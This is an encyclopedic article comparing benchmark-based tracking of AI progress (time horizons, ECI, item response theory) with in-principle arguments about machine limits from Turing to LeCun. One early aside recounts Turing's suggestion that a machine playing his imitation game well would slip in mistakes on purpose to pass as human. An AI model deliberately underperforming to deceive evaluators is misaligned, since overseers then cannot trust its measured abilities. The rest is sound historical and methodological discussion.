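# Tracking AI progress by measured capabilities and rates of improvement, compared with arguments about what machines can do in principle

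## What does it mean to track AI progress by measurement?

Tracking progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by measurement means giving AI systems a fixed set of tasks, scoring the results, and repeating this as new systems come out. The scores show how fast AI has improved on those tasks, and forecasters often extend the trend into the future. An older way of judging where AI is heading is to argue from the nature of machines, minds or a particular learning method that AI can or cannot do something, regardless of current scores. Both approaches appear in a paper that predates the term "artificial intelligence".

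### Turing's test

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up the question "Can machines think?" and declined to answer it in that form. If the meaning of the words depends on how people commonly use them, he reasoned, then an opinion poll could settle the matter, which is absurd. He put a game in the question's place. In its first version an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Typing hides voice and appearance but leaves the subject open: his sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. (The sample answer to the sum is wrong. A machine that played well, Turing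 explained later in the paper, would slip in mistakes on purpose.)

Replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game let Turing make a prediction that other people could check, with a date, a pass mark and a procedure. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He conceded that the game puts the machine at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way and still lose, so a pass would be stronger evidence than a failure.

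Much of Turing's paper answers objections. One group of objections grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but holds that no machine will ever do X, where X might be to have a sense of humour, fall in love, learn from experience or "do something really new". Turing observed that people seldom supported such claims about what machines can do in principle, and he thought they were often extrapolating unconsciously from a poor sample, the thousands of machines they had seen in their lives. Nearly all of those were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and many of their limits came from the very small storage machines had at the time. Other objections, including one from mathematical logic, had real premises, and Turing answered them one at a time.

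Turing was asking whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well", so he did not propose to start straight away by gathering interrogators, trying the existing computers and compiling statistics. Part of his case was an argument in principle that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states. But he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

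### Shared benchmarks

Turing's game has no fixed questions, so two interrogators may reach different verdicts on the same machine. Speech recognition had a related problem in the 1980s, when some developers tested their programs on recordings that nobody else could obtain and barely documented their procedures. If one laboratory reported 95 per cent accuracy and another 90, the difference might have come from the programs or from the recordings.

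In the autumn of 1986, researchers at a meeting of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, discussed plans for common tests. David Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* set out how to run them, using selected material from a shared speech database and input from live speakers. Pallett worked for the National Bureau of Standards, a government body that had no speech recogniser of its own to promote. From 1987, DARPA organised most of its speech and language research around well-defined common tasks and formal numerical evaluation. The arrangement began as a guard against fraud, but it also sped up communication between researchers and let newcomers join without first collecting their own data.

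Measurement also changed how disputes ended. Two teams that disagreed about the right theory of speech could run their programs on the same recordings and count the wrong words, without settling the theory. The result showed only which program did better on those recordings under that counting rule, but both teams had to accept it.

The same practice later moved to public leaderboards, web pages that rank systems by their scores. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* reports that modern systems get only 1.5 to 2 per cent of words wrong on the clean recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of English read aloud. That is close to the level of error in the reference transcripts, and researchers have moved on to noisier speech and more languages. Competition for the top place has also grown expensive. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that companies such as OpenAI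 and Anthropic have competed on a single chart made by METR, a nonprofit of about thirty people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models.

### The basic terms, with an example

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One example is a test of 100 school science questions, each with one right answer out of four, that gives one point per right answer. A system that knows no science will score about 25 by guessing, which is the floor. The ceiling is the highest score a system can reach. It is 100 on paper, but if the answer key has three mistakes, a system that knows the science perfectly will score 97.

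Most of the systems that now take such tests are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that write an answer by making such predictions repeatedly. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, reports that training compute for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, it would grow almost ten-millionfold in a decade. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked and revised it.

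Suppose four models take the science test. The first scores 40 in January, the second 58 in July, the third 52 in October and the fourth 76 the following January. The frontier is the best score any system has reached by a given date, so it runs 40, 58, 58, 76. The October model may be cheaper or faster, but it doesn't move the frontier. By definition, a frontier line can never fall, so a chart of it won't show a decline even when a newer model scores lower.

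The example also shows what can go wrong when someone extends the line. The frontier rose by 18 points every half-year. At that rate, it would reach 94 after another half-year and 112 after the next, which is impossible on a test with 100 questions. The step from 58 to 76 may also have taken more improvement than the step from 40 to 58, since the questions solved later may be much harder. The scores rank the models fairly reliably, but the distances between them depend on which questions are on the test. Forecasters therefore look for scales that have no maximum and whose units mean something outside the test.

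### Three ways to answer one question

Companies and governments now ask questions such as whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to do a software project that would take a skilled person a month.

Trend extrapolation answers by extending a measured rate of improvement. A suitable measure here is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the horizon at around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A working month is about 167 hours, or 200 times as long. Reaching that takes about 7.6 doublings (log₂ 200), which at seven months each would end in the second half of 2029, so the answer is no, though not by much. But METR (2026) later enlarged its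 set of tasks and revised the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which moves the date to around the end of 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a month-long horizon around September 2027. All of these dates are for success half the time, and higher reliability would take longer.

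People who argue in principle set the trend aside and reason from the nature of machines, of minds or of a learning method. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, as Sarma and colleagues report, has argued that the usual language models cannot plan. A month of software work takes a good deal of planning, so if LeCun is right, such a model will not manage it by 2028 or later, though a system of another design might. Arguments in principle can also favour the machine, as Turing's did, but these are less useful for this question, because showing that some imaginable computer could do the project doesn't show that anyone will have built it by 2028.

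In a resource-based forecast, forecasters estimate the computation, data and algorithms a task requires, then estimate when developers will have them. They often cite the human brain as proof that some finite amount is enough. If the project needs a model with 1,000 times the training compute of today's largest, and training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, that model is four to five years away, so the answer is no. If it needs only 30 times as much, the wait is about two years and the chances are about even. This method also relies on extrapolation, but it extrapolates the inputs to AI systems, while the time-horizon method extrapolates their performance.

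In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) divides the field into extrapolation and reasoning from first principles about resources. It seems better to add a third category for arguments such as the claim that language models cannot plan. That claim is also reasoning from first principles, but it doesn't involve a quantity that a bigger computer could supply.

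### What each approach needs to be true

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade "if recent trends hold". AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Two things must be true for that condition to support the forecast.

The measure has to capture the ability in question. In March 2026 METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a month-long project was far longer than anything it had tested. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate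 rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. That is rapid improvement, but it suggests a horizon of a few hours at most on that sort of work. Even at the same doubling time, a trend that starts there reaches a month nearly a year later than one that starts at 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal company data of this kind that the rate of improvement is slower as well.

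The causes of the trend also have to continue, or others of equal strength have to replace them. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, held for more than fifty years, but an observer could not have known from the curve alone that it would. In AI the causes already seem to be shifting. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that METR's researchers estimate that about 80 per cent of the acceleration could come from the use of AI in research and development. A line fitted to data from before 2024 reflects little of this contribution and does not show whether it will grow or run out.

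An argument about what machines can do in principle works only if its premise is true and applies to the systems people actually build. The second condition is easier to overlook. A fact about a program that only predicts the next word may matter little for a reasoning model that keeps notes, runs its own code and reads the error messages. Turing's opponents made a similar mistake when they assumed that the small storage of early machines was a property of all machines. If both conditions hold, the argument outweighs any trend, because a system can't do something impossible no matter how many times its capabilities double.

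A resource-based forecast depends almost entirely on its estimate of the requirement. In the example above, a tenfold error moves the date by about a year and a half. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by several factors of ten, and Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes in such assumptions can shift a forecast by decades. The list of requirements must also be complete. Turing said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He reckoned that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Computers had enough storage on time, since an ordinary home computer in 2000 had roughly that much memory, but no program of the day played the game to his standard. Turing had said that the problem was mainly one of programming. He also had doubts about using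 sixty programmers, and thought it might be quicker to build a machine that learns as a child does and then teach it.

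## What have arguments about the limits of machines predicted?

An argument that machines cannot do something works as a forecast only if it rules out something observable. Some of the best-known arguments about the limits of AI are compatible with any score on any test. Others imply that a certain kind of program will never do a particular task, so a single program of that kind that does the task is enough to refute them.

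### Understanding

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980), who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

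Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. The reply he heard at Berkeley was that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, yet understand no more Chinese than before. Defenders of the reply can say that the man now contains a second system, which understands what he does not. Searle found that absurd, and the two sides have held roughly the same positions since.

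*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Searle's aim as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future. His argument assumes that the computer's answers are perfect, so it doesn't predict what computers will be able to do, and no performance could count against it. Accepting or rejecting it should not change the odds someone gives on a computer finishing a month-long software project by 2028. Carlini (2025) makes the same point in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, where the example is that whether Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human player, "understands" chess has no bearing on who wins.

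### Limits from mathematics

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that minds are not machines. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of starting assumptions and rules of proof. Gödel showed that any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic contains a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". A consistent system cannot prove this formula, because the formula would then be false. The formula is therefore unprovable, as it states, and so it is true. Lucas argued that a computer works by definite rules from definite starting points, so some formal system describes everything it can produce as true. He concluded that for every computer there is a truth that it cannot produce but that a person can see from outside the system.

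Lucas acknowledged that his argument rules out little. He accepted that engineers could build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, but not one machine that simulates every piece, just as there is a number greater than any given number but none greater than all of them. He expected machines to outdo human minds in many respects. Turing had already remarked that a person who catches out one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and that a single trivial difference is enough to show they are not the same.

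The argument still has a gap, because the person must know that the machine's system is consistent to declare the formula true, and Lucas conceded that there is no absolute proof of this. Strictly, Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, the formula is true, and the machine can prove that as well. The physicist Roger Penrose later revived the argument and added that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions numerous objections. They hardly matter to a forecaster, because Lucas ruled out only one observation, a particular machine correctly proving its own Gödel formula, and no employer or benchmark requires that.

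van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim much more. They grant that human thought is a kind of computation and ask what it would cost to build a copy by learning from examples. Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw error-free samples of situations paired with human behaviour, and may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a human might slightly more often than chance. They argue that this problem is intractable: as the situations get more complex, the time and data it needs grow so fast that no realistic amount is enough.

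The proof works by contradiction. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone is given sample inputs with yes-or-no labels and must work out whether some small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does appreciably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that no fast method can solve this problem, given the usual assumptions of the field. But if Dr Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could solve it quickly by running her method on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance on fresh ones, so she cannot have one. van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even to have one coherent human capacity, such as language.

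Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out a flaw in the proof. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data, but human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. The same mathematics would also show that learning to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, is intractable, yet programs learned to do that more than a decade ago. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, only that nobody has proved it infeasible.

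In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is in general intractable to decide whether any setting of a network's weights fits a given set of examples, even if the network has only two hidden units. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that the two facts are compatible because the theorem concerns the worst case, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier.

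van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that current systems look successful. Such systems, they reply, are wrong in exponentially many situations, and anyone who finds them very human-like is not testing them critically enough. This makes their claim hard to refute, since a good result can always count as a sign of a weak test. Yet their formal pass mark is only "better than chance", where chance means picking a behaviour at random from all possible ones. A language model that answers everyday questions acceptably seems to have cleared that mark long ago. And a program need not resemble a person to do a person's work, so even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out the month-long software project.

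*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) makes the still broader claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers can only run models, and that science has only partial models of complex systems such as a human being in a changing environment. The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity, the property that one history, followed long enough, has the same average as all possible histories taken together. They illustrate its absence with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, so their wealth is multiplied by about √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5 per cent. Someone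 who knew only the group average would badly misjudge that player's future. Machine learning likewise comes with guarantees only if future data resemble the training data, and Landgrebe and Smith say that in human affairs they never fully do.

A system can keep working after the guarantee that it will work has lapsed. People also have only past experience to learn from, and they cope with a changing world well enough. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss rising benchmark scores because of leaked questions and badly built tests, but such faults would show that scores overstate what models can do, not that further progress is impossible. They accept that language models are useful partial models and are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. Like Lucas, they argue that no machine can do everything people can, but they don't rule out any particular ability, and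 most forecasts are about particular abilities.

### Claims about particular methods

The most accurate claims about the limits of machines named the method and the task exactly. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts a 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's new machine, the perceptron, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron was an early neural network. Its single-layer form multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that there are many tasks such a device cannot do.

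The simplest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is yes only when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron with weights a and b answers yes when the weighted sum of the inputs is greater than a threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the answer must be no, so t is at least 0. Either input alone must give a yes, so a and b are each greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights and threshold gets all four cases right, so no training can ever make a perceptron do so.

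A network with one more layer solves the problem easily, as Minsky and Papert knew. In the same book, they judged, without proving it, that extending the perceptron to many layers would probably prove sterile. The theorem still holds, but that judgement has held up poorly, since today's language models are networks of many layers. People who recall only that Minsky and Papert "showed the limits of neural networks" tend to confuse the two.

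The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked a different method, programming with explicit rules. He held that everyday skill depends on common sense, which nobody can write down as rules, so rule-based programs would fail outside narrow settings. In 1965, according to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, he advised that nothing could be done "directly" towards machines with human-like intelligence, and that researchers should aim for a partnership in which computers do what they do best. Dreyfus was much nearer the truth than the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had declared in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" from rules supplied by specialists, but the systems proved brittle. Mitchell explains that the specialists relied on knowledge they were not aware of, so they left it out of the rules.

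Dreyfus's more specific claims fared worse. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his claim that a robot arm run by a digital computer would probably never be quick enough for ping-pong. Engineers had robots playing the game by the 1980s. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program played even at amateur level, and in 1967 he lost to one. He replied that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones would do. That is a fair reading of the sentence, though few people at the time seem to have taken it that way.

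In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because it sees the form of language but never the things language refers to. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and then impersonates one of them. When the other asks how to build a coconut catapult or fight off a bear, the octopus has no experience of coconuts or bears. In *To Dissect an Octopus*'s account of the argument, it would probably fall back on vague, plausible replies. In an appendix to their paper, Bender and Koller had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

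This claim was already out of date when they presented the paper in July 2020. That May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which had also learned from text alone and got essentially every two-digit addition right after seeing a few examples. The case for the larger claim rests on the point in *To Dissect an Octopus* that the scenarios are illustrations, not diagnostic tests, so a system could give good advice about bears and still lack meaning. On that reading, GPT-3's results don't refute the argument, but the argument, like Searle's, doesn't rule out any behaviour.

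### LeCun's compounding errors

LeCun based his objection on language models being autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. In posts on social media, he let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and he called such models "doomed".

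*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) introduces the argument with a 100-token answer, which is correct about 37 per cent of the time if e is 1 per cent. For 1,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one correct answer in 23,000. At error rates near 1 per cent, the argument therefore implies that long outputs cannot usually be correct. But reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and this improves their performance on hard problems.

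The formula is correct as algebra, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, questions its assumption that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong at 1 per cent of tokens, and that once it is wrong, it has a 10 per cent chance at each token of noticing and fixing the mistake. In the long run it will be on the right track 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 91 per cent, of the time, whether it writes 1,000 tokens or 100,000. The chance that 1,000 tokens contain no mistakes is still 0.004 per cent, but users only need the final answer to be right.

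Outside checks help even if the model never notices its own errors. If the 1,000 tokens are divided into ten stages of 100, another program can test each stage, as programmers do with code. A stage passes 37 per cent of the time, so it takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole job takes about 2,700 tokens. With only one check at the end, the model would need some 23,000 complete attempts, or 23 million tokens, to produce one correct answer. The advantage of checking in stages disappears in work where nobody can tell a good stage from a bad one, and LeCun's formula is then closer to the truth.

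The risk is also not spread evenly across tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If 90 tokens in a thousand-token answer each had a 1 per cent risk of error and the rest had none, the answer would be right about 40 per cent of the time, even without any correction.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument, which explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. A commenter on the essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* had already objected to this assumption. A model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

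Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. LeCun kept his conclusion, though, and repeated it in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. Brown University (2026) reports a talk in which he called for systems built around a "world model", which predicts the effects of an action and can therefore be used for planning. He may be right that such systems will do better, but the error formula is no longer much of a reason to think so. The formula is also consistent with the trend lines. Halving the error rate e doubles the length of answer that a model gets right half the time, so if developers keep halving e at a steady pace, the formula predicts that this length will keep doubling at the same pace.

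The psychologist Gary Marcus made the vaguest of these claims in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay of March 2022. He argued that bigger networks and more data would not by themselves bring reliability or real comprehension, and that developers would need hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols. He didn't say at what level of performance progress would stall, or when. Whether he was right depends on what he meant by a wall. Models kept improving, as GPT-4 showed a year later, but they also kept making things up for a good while at least. Carlini, a critic of such arguments, mentions that Anthropic's Claude kept reporting spelling and grammar errors that weren't in the draft of his 2025 essay. Marcus has defended his claim about reliability, and has added that models which now write and run code are the hybrids he was asking for.

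### The first-step fallacy

One objection to trend lines is that the measured improvements, even if real, may not be progress towards AI. Dreyfus made this objection by describing a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. As Mitchell quotes him, the fallacy is to claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell finds the same fallacy in claims that the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 were each a step towards general intelligence.

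The monkey's climb is real and measurable. An observer could plot its height every minute and extend the line to predict the next few minutes correctly. The forecast fails if the line runs past the top of the tree, or if climbing doesn't lead to the place the observer cares about. Extrapolating from day-long software tasks to month-long ones runs mainly the first risk. Extrapolating from software tasks to general intelligence runs both, and the fallacy is a serious objection to that kind of claim. But the objection doesn't include an estimate of where progress will stop. A critic could have raised it against GPT-2 and every model since, and it would have sounded equally good each time, however much the next model improved.

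Carlini, a computer-security researcher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, used to hold a similar view. He describes people trying to reach the moon with ever taller towers, then with a hot-air balloon, which goes higher but can't get there either. He argues that the comparison is flawed because physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail, and nobody has found such a law for language models. People could have known the balloon's limit more than a century before the first balloon flight, because in 1648 Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a barometer up a mountain and found that the air gets thinner.

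Instead of a law, Carlini found a series of limits that people had proposed and models had then partly exceeded. One was that language models cannot generalise from a few examples, but OpenAI's o3 solved puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark after seeing fewer than four, though at great expense. Another was that a model can't surpass its training data, but models that learned chess from the games of weak players have played better than any of those players. A third was that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token and so cannot solve problems that take many steps. This mattered much less once models worked through problems over thousands of tokens. Carlini had proposed two of the limits himself. Around 2021, he was fairly sure that training a model to predict the next word would never produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs, or any internal model of the world.

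He still believes that something fundamental will get in the way, though he admits that he has no idea what. He thinks both a plateau and systems better than human experts are possible within five years. His reply seems suitably modest, because it undermines critics' confidence about where the limit is without assuring forecasters that progress will continue.

### Why the record is hard to score

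Counting hits and misses rarely works for these claims because most have no date, and events can prove a claim that machines will *never* do something wrong but can't prove it right. Suppose critics had made ten true claims of this kind and ten false ones. Some years later, the record might show six failures, no successes and fourteen unresolved claims, which would make the critics look hopeless even though half their claims were true. Only a proof, as with the perceptron, can settle such a claim in the critic's favour. The optimists' predictions are easier to score because several of them had dates, such as Simon's twenty-year prediction, which expired in 1980.

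Many statements that readers remember as predictions only described what AI could do at the time. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the skills needed for charades were "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today", which doesn't imply that AI would still lack them in 2026. Carlini asks for a clear distinction between "can not" and "currently do not", which critics have often failed to make. Claims about a method also tend to last longer than the method itself. When a model learns from images or runs its own code, someone defending a claim about language models can say that it is no longer a *pure* language model. The original claim is then not refuted, but it applies to a kind of system that few people still use.

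People remember the failed claims about limits more readily than the ones that held, because a model doing what an expert called impossible makes a good story. Carlini says that the history of machine learning is littered with such cases, and that in several of them a model that already existed had refuted the claim. Sceptics are selective too, and regularly cite Simon's failed forecast. A fair measure of how often such predictions are right would need a list of claims compiled before their outcomes were known.

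Carlini suggests that sceptics state in advance what specific result would change their minds. He has offered to write a paper with anyone who can name tasks that people find trivial and future models will fail, and puts his own chance of winning at about 70 per cent. Marcus went further in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably answering questions about a novel, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Marcus would have lost if AI could do three of the five by 2029, but Musk did not take the bet.

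## How are scores from many tests put on one scale?

The bet Marcus offered needs only a yes or no on each task. A trend line needs a number that can keep rising for years, and no single test provides one, because a test easy enough to measure OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is far too easy for a model of 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes one test that is too hard to tell two models apart and one that is too easy. GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, though o3 is clearly better.

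Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, join many tests into one long scale. They borrow the idea from item response theory, a family of statistical methods for estimating test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers.

### The formula

Each model m gets one number, its ability C_m. Each benchmark b gets two, a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is then

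score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as ability moves from that point. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a narrow range of ability. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a gentler slope.

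The formula can also be used to estimate a model's ability from its score. If s is the score as a proportion, the ability is D_b + ln(s/(1 − s))/α_b. Equal increases in score therefore don't mean equal increases in ability. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.04 units of ability, and going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, so abilities estimated from nearly perfect scores are unreliable.

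### Three models and two tests

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a model released between them has taken both. For now, assume that both tests have a slope of 1 and that the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not taken | 73% | 4 |

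The old model scored 50 per cent on the easy test, which puts it at 0, level with that test's difficulty. The middle model scored 88 per cent on the same test, which puts it at 2. It scored 27 per cent on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. The new model scored 73 per cent on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. Although the old and new models have no test in common, the formula predicts that the old model would score about 5 per cent on the hard test and the new model about 98 per cent on the easy one.

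The positions of the hard test and the new model both depend on the middle model's scores. If the middle model had got 92 per cent on the easy test, perhaps through a few lucky guesses, the hard test and the new model would both move up by 0.44 units, while the old model would not move. The assumed slopes matter even more. If the hard test has a slope of 2, its difficulty is 2.5 and the new model's ability is only 3. The models stay in the same order, but the distance from old to new shrinks by a quarter. Scores from a second model on both tests would determine the slope. If that model were 1 unit more able than the middle one, it would score 50 per cent on a hard test with a slope of 1, and 73 per cent on one with a slope of 2.

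Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The data don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would change no prediction, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. They therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

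On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The program isn't given release dates or training compute, but the ability of the best models still rises in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67). The difficulty estimates for the newest tests are less certain and probably too high, because few models do well on them yet and nearly all the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve.

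### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which requires at least four benchmark scores per model. The ECI rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. These two scores have no margin of error because they are fixed by definition. The two models were 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 ECI points.

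By that conversion, ten points are about 0.42 units. On a test with WinoGrande's slope, a ten-point gain multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 1.5, which would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 60. On a test three times as steep, the same gain would raise it to about 78 per cent.

The scale's zero is arbitrary, as in Celsius, so a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130. Equal gaps don't represent equal amounts of useful work or research effort either. The index doesn't include price or speed. Ho and colleagues extended their line to about 4.4 units by October 2028, but admit that it is unclear what even a score of 3 means in itself. One way to give such scores meaning is to convert them into time horizons, with which they correlate well.

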